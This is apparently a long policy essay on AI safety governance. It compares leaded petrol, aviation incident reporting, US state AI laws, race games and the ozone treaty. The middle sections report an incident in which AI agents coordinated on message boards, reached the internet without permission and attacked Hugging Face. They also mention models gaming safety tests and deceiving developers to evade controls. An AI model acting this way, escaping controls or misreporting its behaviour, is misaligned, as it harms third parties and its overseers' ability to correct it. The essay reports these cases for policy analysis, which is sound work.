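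In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died after hallucinations and convulsions, and more than 30 others fell ill. By the spring of 1925 the lead additive had killed about 15 workers, including those who died at two other sites. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol. Midgley washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters to show that it was safe, although he had needed time off with lead poisoning the year before.

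Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925, and the US Surgeon General called a conference in Washington. One industry speaker called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Alice Hamilton, Harvard's expert on industrial poisons, urged chemists to find something else. Other options included blends of petrol and alcohol, which Midgley himself had tried, but it took far more alcohol than lead to get the same effect, and the blends offered General Motors less to patent. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had warned that poisoning from exhaust fumes would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

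Robert Kehoe, a doctor who worked for the industry, told the conference that the companies would give up the additive if anyone could show a real danger, but not on the basis of opinions. This put the burden of proof on the critics, who had no money for research and no access to the factories.

A committee of seven experts then studied the question for about seven months. They examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers in Ohio, and found no clear cases of lead poisoning from the petrol. In January 1926 they reported that there were no good grounds for a ban, but they warned that harm might take longer to appear and asked for publicly funded studies to continue. The government did not carry out those studies. Leaded petrol went back on sale that year, and by the mid-1930s it made up about 90% of American petrol.

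For the next four decades, nearly all the research on it came from people the industry paid. Kehoe was Ethyl's chief medical adviser and also ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati that General Motors, DuPont and Ethyl had funded. He argued that everyone naturally has some lead in their body, that the body gets rid of the lead it takes in, and that lead does no harm below 80 micrograms per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood. To support the first claim, he pointed to Mexican villagers who lived far from cars and still had lead in their bodies, but they ate from lead-glazed dishes.

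Kehoe's work helped protect factory workers, and there is nothing wrong with asking for evidence. But his sponsors paid for most of the research that could have provided it, and they had no reason to look for slight damage in children.

The first serious challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. While measuring lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth, he found that lead from the air and from laboratory equipment contaminated his samples, so he built an extremely clean laboratory that let him measure much smaller amounts. In a 1965 paper, he estimated that Americans had about 100 times as much lead in their bodies as they would have had naturally. If he was right, the levels Kehoe called normal were common but not natural. Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal, thought it naive, and recommended publishing it so that others could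 see its faults. Patterson and his colleagues later found that lead in Greenland's ice had risen steeply since about 1940.

Patterson had shown that people carried far too much lead, but not that it harmed them. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues published a study of lead in the baby teeth, which store it, of schoolchildren near Boston. None of the children compared had obvious lead poisoning, but 58 with high levels in their teeth scored about 4.5 points lower on an IQ test than 100 with low levels, after the researchers allowed for differences such as the parents' intelligence. In 1991 two psychologists who had served as expert witnesses for lead companies accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. Inquiries criticised parts of his work but cleared him of misconduct, and studies in several countries supported the main finding.

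By 1979 the American phase-out had already started, largely for a different reason. Carmakers needed catalytic converters to meet new limits on smog, and lead ruins the converters. The EPA therefore made most large filling stations offer unleaded petrol from July 1974. It also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in ordinary petrol to protect health. Ethyl sued, arguing that the agency had not proved that lead from petrol harmed anyone. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the order by five to four. The law allowed the agency to act against fuels that "will endanger" health, and the majority decided that this covered a significant risk, even without proof of harm.

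A national health survey happened to be collecting blood samples at the time, so the results were soon measurable. Between early 1976 and early 1980, the average blood lead level fell by 37%, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, while the amount of lead used in petrol fell by about half. By 1988–91 the average was 2.8. Food companies were also removing lead solder from cans, which explains part of the fall, but in the first survey blood lead followed petrol sales closely.

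The survey also influenced policy. The Reagan administration had considered relaxing the limits on lead, but in 1985 the EPA announced a cut of about 90% in the amount allowed. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Many poorer countries still used it in 2002, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, more than 98 years after the first sale. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

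### Which duty might have ended it sooner?

Requiring approval before sale might have made little difference. The 1925 committee reviewed the product while it was off the market, much as an approval process would have, and allowed it back on sale. No seven-month study could have detected a slight harm that took years to develop.

The most promising duty is to keep investigating, as the committee recommended. The law could have made Ethyl pay for long-term studies that it did not control, required regular measurements of lead in the public's blood, and opened all the results to other scientists. Researchers in the 1920s could not have measured lead as precisely as Patterson did. But in 1943 two Boston doctors reported that 19 of 20 children who seemed to have recovered from lead poisoning later had trouble at school. An independent research programme could have followed up that finding about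 30 years before the phase-out began.

Better evidence would have taken away the best argument fuel companies and carmakers had, which was that nobody had shown any harm. They would still have resisted, so action would not have been guaranteed.

### How aviation learns from mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

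The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting system in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over the reports in 1976. The system works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of a mistake or hazard.
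2. NASA's analysts read it, call the person if they need to know more, and send out an alert if the danger is urgent.
3. They remove names and other identifying details before adding reports to a public database.
4. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it does not fine the person or suspend their licence, provided that they reported it within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and have not committed another violation in the past five years.

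The immunity does not cover crimes or accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has been fully independent of the transport department since 1975, investigates accidents. It can take control of wreckage, demand records and compel witnesses to testify. It finds causes and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone, and a claimant cannot use its conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The manufacturer and the airline can lend technical experts to an investigation but not lawyers.

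Flying has become much safer since then. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Reporting and investigation do not account for all of this improvement, because the risk was already falling before 1975 and airlines also got better engines, flight simulators, and devices that warn pilots about nearby mountains and aircraft. No comparable country kept its accidents secret for decades, so there is no comparison case for measuring the system's effect. The number of voluntary reports also does not show how common a hazard is.

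Some individual improvements are easier to trace. In 1978 a United Airlines plane ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain was busy with a landing-gear problem and the rest of the crew failed to press their concerns about fuel. The NTSB recommended training crews to speak up and captains to listen, whereas a court looking for someone to blame might have considered only the captain's mistakes. Airlines around the world adopted such training.

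### Three state laws on AI

American AI law mainly requires developers to report to the authorities and the public. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and place their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the laws apply to any such developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, wherever the developer is based.

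| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| What large developers must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | The same, plus risk summaries that a computer can read and redacted audit reports |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
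| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million |

Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* is the source for the Illinois penalty. Even $3 million is only 0.6% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Victims cannot sue under the Illinois law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, so enforcement depends on the attorney general.

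If an incident threatens someone's life, Illinois shortens the deadline to 24 hours, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and California does the same. Large developers must also send both states regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. This duty matters because the public has no other way to learn about a model that never goes on sale.

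The audits are the biggest addition. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, the law firm Cooley describes a wider shift from trusting developers' own documents to having outsiders verify them. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of audits is premature, because companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or disprove, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model can also do well on a safety test because its training taught it to game such tests. Cotra concludes that the evidence has to be open so that other researchers can work out what a good standard would be.

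The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophe, and loss of control or theft of a model if it kills or injures someone. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it did not have to report the attack. It would have had an even stronger case for not reporting the alert of 27 June.

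If that alert had been reportable, a 15-day deadline would have given OpenAI until 12 July, by which time its agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 30 June, eight days before the agents set up the message board they used to plan the attack. New York and Illinois have chosen 72 hours, which is more useful, but it would help in a case like this only if the law covered near misses, which make up most of the reports in aviation's system.

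### How outside investigators got into OpenAI

None of the three state laws creates an accident investigator like the NTSB. According to two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Hugging Face told the police about the attack, but no government agency has both the authority and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. Outsiders have therefore been able to investigate only when invited.

METR's *Updates* include a proposal, dated 28 July 2026, for how independent researchers could investigate misbehaving AI agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to deeper investigation, preferably by outsiders. The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed terms for METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra to investigate the Hugging Face attack with Ryan Greenblatt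 of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI added one about whether the design of the cybersecurity test had contributed. The agreement omitted three topics from the proposal: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how their training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI also chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards agents had used in May and a break-in to OpenAI's systems that continued after 13 July.

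The investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI. The first data had gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They interviewed nine researchers and received about 1.2 million entries from the message board. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. METR took no payment, though OpenAI let the team use about $400,000 worth of its AI models for free.

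They needed those models because there was far too much for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack, did most of the analysis. It made errors that took some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators found no sign that it had lied, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

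OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators could describe the terms of their access and say whether OpenAI had cut anything important. Readers could therefore see the limits on the investigation, and many objected to them. In a letter to OpenAI, Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release. He complained that OpenAI had not released its logs or said how often its models had reached the internet without permission. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that the work was not independent because future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

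The report contained much that OpenAI would have preferred not to be true. But the investigators could not follow the evidence beyond 13 July or into OpenAI's training methods, where the explanation may lie. The NTSB would not have faced these limits.

Anthropic has since agreed to give METR more access and more freedom to publish. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic could veto or redact anything in METR's reviews of its risk reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under those terms. They saw only the company's own report, although Anthropic removed nothing from their review. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to that of employees. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом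 на рівні співробітників*, reports that the team has six researchers, who get company laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up its veto and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data or the design of its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

### Secrets and security

Companies most often object to disclosure because it would help their competitors. Some of their secrets are valuable, and a law that forced developers to publish them could speed up the AI race it was meant to make safer. Giving investigators full access but the public only part of the information would meet much of this objection. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, works with confidential design information, and it publishes transcripts of cockpit recordings but not the recordings themselves.

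Anthropic could still redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment of AI research at the company, and it removed most of the key evidence. Readers of Kehoe's papers also got conclusions without much of the data. METR's position is better than Kehoe's because the companies do not pay for its assessments, and it publishes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But, as Cotra complains, other scientists still cannot check its reasoning.

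Security is a stronger reason for silence. A detailed account of how agents escaped from a test could help someone else's agents, or a criminal, do the same. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software usually tell the maker first and publish later, often after 90 days, so that the maker has time to fix the problem but cannot hide it forever. Developers could treat most escapes the same way. A delay would not make instructions for a biological weapon less dangerous, so those should go only to officials who need them.

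### Getting people to report, and someone to act

Reporting duties can also discourage honesty, because a company that looks hard for incidents and reports them all will seem more dangerous than one that does not look. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for a law requiring written notice whenever a model bypasses security controls. According to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, researchers then said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more websites than the company had disclosed.

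Some of the best evidence that protection from punishment increases reporting comes from Denmark. Air traffic controllers there filed about 15 incident reports a year until a 2001 law made reporting confidential and shielded those who reported. They filed about 980 in the following year, because they had begun to report incidents that previously went unrecorded.

NASA's confidential reporting system would be harder to copy for AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but there are so few leading AI laboratories that anyone who reads about a swarm of agents at one of them can guess which laboratory it was. Immunity also suits a tired pilot better than a large company, which might report an incident mainly to avoid paying for it. A sensible compromise would be to protect engineers who report promptly, and to reduce a company's fines if it reports early without reducing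 what it owes to victims.

Even complete reporting does not prevent accidents if nobody acts on the reports. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found records of 15,214 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners had come close to one another near the airport, including 85 when they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA already had this information before the collision. Axios reported that, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had likewise traced an alert to agents using an earlier message board.

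A duty to reply to recommendations can help. When the NTSB recommends a change, the transport department must answer in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. The NTSB keeps a public record of the answers, and by its own count organisations adopt more than 80% of its recommendations. The state agencies that will receive AI incident reports could publish a similar record of their recommendations and what each developer did in response. Casar wrote to OpenAI asking for full answers by 15 September, but a letter from a single member of Congress does not oblige a company to give them.

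## Agreements that depend on others doing their part

An AI company can report every dangerous test but refuse to stop testing because it expects its competitors to continue. It might gladly slow down if they did too. This is a *collective-action problem*: all the companies gain if they all hold back, but each has a reason not to. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* (Jagers, Harring and colleagues, 2019) defines the hardest kind by two conditions. Each party does better by pursuing its own interest, whatever the others do, but when all of them do so, they end up worse off than if all had cooperated. The temptation is *free riding*, which means benefiting from others' restraint or effort without contributing.

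### Two kinds of race

Suppose two AI developers can each either race or be cautious, which means finishing their safety tests before they train the next model. The table ranks the outcomes for one developer, with higher numbers being better. The other developer faces the same choice.

| | The other is cautious | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if racing always pays | 4 | 1 |
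| Race, if assurance is enough | 2 | 1 |

Both developers prefer joint caution (3) to a joint race (1), and both fear being cautious alone (0). If racing is always the better choice for each developer, they face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. A developer then gets 4 instead of 3 by racing against a cautious rival, and 1 instead of 0 by racing against one that also races, so it will race whatever it expects the rival to do.

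In the assurance version, or stag hunt, racing alone has a payoff of only 2, perhaps because an accident would ruin the winner as well. A developer that trusts its rival to be cautious then prefers to be cautious too. If the numbers measure real gains, it should be cautious whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be cautious. If the payoff for being cautious alone were much worse, say −5, it would need to be about 86% sure of its rival's caution.

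The two versions need different remedies. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) distinguishes verification, which tells each party whether the others are complying, from enforcement, which makes breaking the agreement less attractive. Verification may be enough where the parties lack only trust. But if racing is always the better choice, a party that knows its rival is being cautious still does better by racing. A penalty of 2 for racing would lower the 4 to 2 and the 1 to −1, making caution the better choice in both columns.

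It is not clear which version describes AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) treats races for more capable models as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. People who favour racing usually argue that the first country with AGI (AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of thinking) could dominate all the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a race makes catastrophes more likely, including for the winner, and that the winner's lead may be too small for domination because rivals can steal or imitate its models. Racing also encourages others to race. When the two lower the payoffs to reflect the extra danger and the doubtful lead, racing alone is worth the same as joint caution, so racing is no longer always the better choice. With those payoffs, though, a selfish developer still has no reason to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position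 on what to do about a rival who is certain to race.

The answer may depend on how dangerous careless development is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which two players each run an AI company. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study in which language models played the same game, describes the rules. The race lasts nine rounds on average. Unsafe development earns more than safe development in every round, and the company that makes more progress wins a prize of 100. But unsafe choices also increase a company's risk of losing everything at the end.

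Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. A player who is always unsafe against a safe opponent can expect 121.6 multiplied by the same chance, while the safe opponent gets only 5.4. For players who choose one policy and keep to it, the numbers work out as follows:

| Risk of disaster for a company that is always unsafe | Result |
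|---|---|
| Below 13% | Both do better in a joint race |
| 13% to 51% | Racing pays whatever the other does, but both would prefer joint caution |
| 51% to 92% | Caution pays if the other is cautious |
| Above 92% | Caution pays whatever the other does |

So two companies that agree about the rules of the race may still disagree about whether trust is enough, because one thinks the risk is 30% and the other 60%. Players who fell behind were also more likely to take risks, as the experiment's title indicates. The game is optimistic in that a careless company ruins only itself. A real AI disaster would also harm other people, which leaves the company with less reason to be careful.

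### Students try to avoid a shared loss

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether people would pay to prevent a disaster that threatened all of them. They divided students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the group reached €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If it did not, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it all, depending on the group.

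A student who paid a fair share of €20 would keep the other €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody paid anything, each student could expect to keep €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Only the groups facing a 90% risk therefore had a strong financial reason to reach the target, but only five of those ten groups did, and the other five narrowly missed it. One of the ten groups at 50% succeeded, and none at 10%. Milinski told IPS News that "as groups get larger, cooperation goes down".

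The students in that experiment knew exactly how much they needed to pay. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, examined what happens when people are unsure of the amount. They put 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and each chip bought paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost about €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

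Half of the groups knew they needed 150 chips. For the others, a spinning wheel set the number needed, between 100 and 200, after they had bought their chips. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether the students knew the exact size of the loss, but this made no significant difference.

| | Groups that knew the threshold | Groups that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average purchase | 151 to 156 chips | 77 to 80 chips |
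| Groups that avoided disaster | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Students who bought fewer chips than they had pledged | 2% | 75% to 82% |

The reason is that uncertainty about the threshold changed the value of one more chip. In a group that was one chip short of a known threshold, a student could spend €1 to avoid losing €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip after the hundredth reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That was worth 15 cents to the buyer, plus the 5-cent payment, so buying an expensive chip for €1 lost the buyer 80 cents. The same chip was worth €2 to the ten students together, so uncertainty had turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

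The two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold did so because one person in each bought far fewer chips than promised. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that talking had a similar limit. It helped cooperative players keep going after a bad start, but did not change the behaviour of determined free riders.

In a follow-up study, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) found that groups often succeeded despite some uncertainty, provided the range of possible thresholds was narrow enough. According to a review of later experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none.

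Student games are good at isolating a cause. The groups differed only in whether they knew the threshold, so that knowledge almost certainly explains the difference in results. But the games cannot show how likely governments or companies are to cooperate. The students all had the same money, played for small sums and answered only to themselves, while a prime minister answers to voters and a chief executive to shareholders. Jagers and colleagues think that small experiments are a poor guide to global problems, where people cannot watch one another and usually need an outside authority. That criticism is weaker for the companies that train the most capable AI models, because they are fewer than the students in one of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups.

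Nobody knows how capable an AI model has to be before it could cause a catastrophe, and estimates differ widely. If companies respond to this uncertainty as the students did, fear of a catastrophe will lead them to promise restraint but not to keep the promise.

### How the ozone treaty changed the incentives

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, in which industrialised countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999.

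Several things made this easier. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when it no longer expected strict rules and saw no market for more expensive chemicals. It resumed the work when rules became likely again, and could then sell the replacements. The United States also had good reason to act even if no other country did. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that US controls alone would bring Americans about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion.

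Other countries still had a reason to free ride, and the treaty dealt with this in four ways:

- *A minimum membership.* The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries, which together accounted for two-thirds of the world's use in 1986, had ratified it. No country had to go first alone.
- *Trade limits.* From 1990 members could not buy CFCs from outsiders, and from 1993 they could not sell to them. They also agreed to restrict imports of products containing CFCs. A country that stayed out to protect its refrigerator factories risked losing its customers.
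- *Money and time for poorer countries.* Developing countries got ten extra years. China and India still stayed out until members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund for the extra cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion.
- *Scheduled revision.* Scientists have to review the evidence at least every four years, and members can tighten existing limits by a vote that binds all of them. By 1992 the promise to halve CFC use had become a promise by industrialised countries to end nearly all of it by 1996.

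Barrett and Dannenberg describe the Montreal Protocol's trade limits as a way to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game of assurance. Once most countries belong, a country that stays out loses more from reduced trade with members than it gains from free riding. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009. According to the treaty's 2022 scientific assessment, countries have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, and the ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica.

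All countries were supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, used in insulating foam, by 2010, but some people cheated. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount in the air was falling more slowly than expected, and calculated that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Investigators from a campaign group then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government raided factories, and global emissions soon fell back close to their earlier level.

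The Montreal Protocol's reporting system would not have exposed the illegal production of CFC-11, because nobody reports illegal production. Scientists discovered it because CFC-11 escapes into the air, which anyone can sample, and even then it took them about six years.

### Which of these advantages does AI have?

| What helped to protect the ozone layer | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes for the most capable models, but people can copy and modify models with downloadable weights |
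| Substitutes | Only for some uses |
| Trade limits on outsiders | Possible for advanced chips and for access to large markets |
| Help for poorer countries | No comparable fund |
| Scheduled revision | Easy to include in an agreement |
| Evidence that outsiders can collect | Very little |

The lack of substitutes for frontier AI is a serious difference from the ozone case. A refrigerator with a new coolant keeps food just as cold, so the ozone treaty required consumers to give up very little. AI companies sell capability, so limiting it removes some of what customers would pay for. Ordinary software or a smaller model can replace a frontier model for simple jobs such as sorting invoices, but not for discovering new medicines.

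Trade limits are more promising, because the most advanced chips come from only a few suppliers. Governments could refuse to sell them to countries or companies that reject an agreement. That would require the United States and China to both support the agreement, whereas the United States has so far aimed its chip restrictions largely at China. Governments in large markets could also require the same safety measures from every developer selling there. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that a treaty on oil tankers worked partly because each country that adopted its equipment standard gave the others more reason to adopt it. But a market rule has less effect on a model that a company uses only internally.

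An AI agreement would also need a way to detect violations, comparable to air samples. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, but an outsider cannot tell what companies are training in them. Inspectors would need access to the computers or to records of how companies use them.

### What governments have agreed

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies as the first signatories and describes the call as open to more. The next day, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) listed nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc,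 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

Developers that signed the call promise to build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. They also promise to disclose known risks and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies are to share warnings of serious incidents. These commitments could help with assurance, but the call has no deadlines, common risk limits or penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks means of enforcement. The text also seems to have changed between versions. Canada's version asks for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification, though the Dutch text does not explain how to check that signatories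 keep their promises.

The two countries that matter most are talking separately. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for AI to remain "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that, as Voice of America (November 2026) pointed out in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*

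An incident channel is useful in either kind of race, because it could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. An unwritten agreement on military decisions is much weaker, because neither side can easily accuse the other of breaking a promise if they never agreed on its wording.

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, November 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to address AI risks. *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (Libnanews, 2026) reported that plan on the day of the Paris meeting, and three weeks later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, named it the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the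 sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) says the compact covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The G20 may be a better place to start than the UN, because it includes the United States, China and most of the countries where large AI companies operate. The ozone treaty also started with far fewer countries than it has now. But the G20 works by consensus and has no inspectors, so its members would still need to have another body check compliance.

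### OpenAI's proposed limit and Anthropic's objections

Some of the most specific proposals have come from companies. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far their systems can exceed human abilities. They worried that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but companies would have to prove their safeguards before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

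A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that the limits could depend partly on *perplexity*, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code and reports the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

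According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. If the loss is measured with natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under the proposed agreement, companies would not pass the first limit until their methods of monitoring AI behaviour reached a definite milestone.

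Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections to the measure:

1. *Companies' scores are not comparable.* Each company tests its models on its own code, and some code is easier to predict than other code.
2. *Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable.* Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904. Anthropic's internal index of capability gives them 127 and 142.5. The difference comes from training after the stage that perplexity measures.
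3. *A limit could make companies take a more dangerous route.* If they could not improve the first stage of training, they would do more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results.

The first objection is the easiest to meet, because an independent body could keep a secret set of test code and use it on every model. The other two are more serious. A limit on perplexity alone would restrict only one source of a model's capabilities, so companies would need a second limit on what finished models can do. But tests of what models can do become outdated or teach models to do well on tests. Kaplan's post also suggests placing outside evaluators inside companies. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay includes this proposal.

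An exact number would still be useful, since people can check a loss of 0.76 more easily than a promise to be careful. But it would not work like the known threshold in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when countries know where a catastrophe begins, "nature herself enforces an agreement" to avoid it. Nobody has shown that AI becomes catastrophic at a particular loss. A company that went slightly past the limit might suffer no harm and gain many customers, so the penalty would have to come from other companies or from governments.

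### Would an agreement be legal?

Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing on how much they will produce, because customers then get less or pay more. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

The subscribers will have to show more than similar opinions. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled that a claim of this kind needs facts that suggest an actual agreement, and that parallel behaviour is not enough. Since 1961 the Court has also protected companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. A company can also pause its work by itself without breaking competition law. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its top models in September at a "real competitive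 cost".

A signed agreement between companies to stop at a certain capability would be legally riskier, because their argument for slowing down together resembles one the Supreme Court rejected in 1978. A society of engineers had argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, unsafe buildings. The court ruled that a group cannot defend a restriction by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

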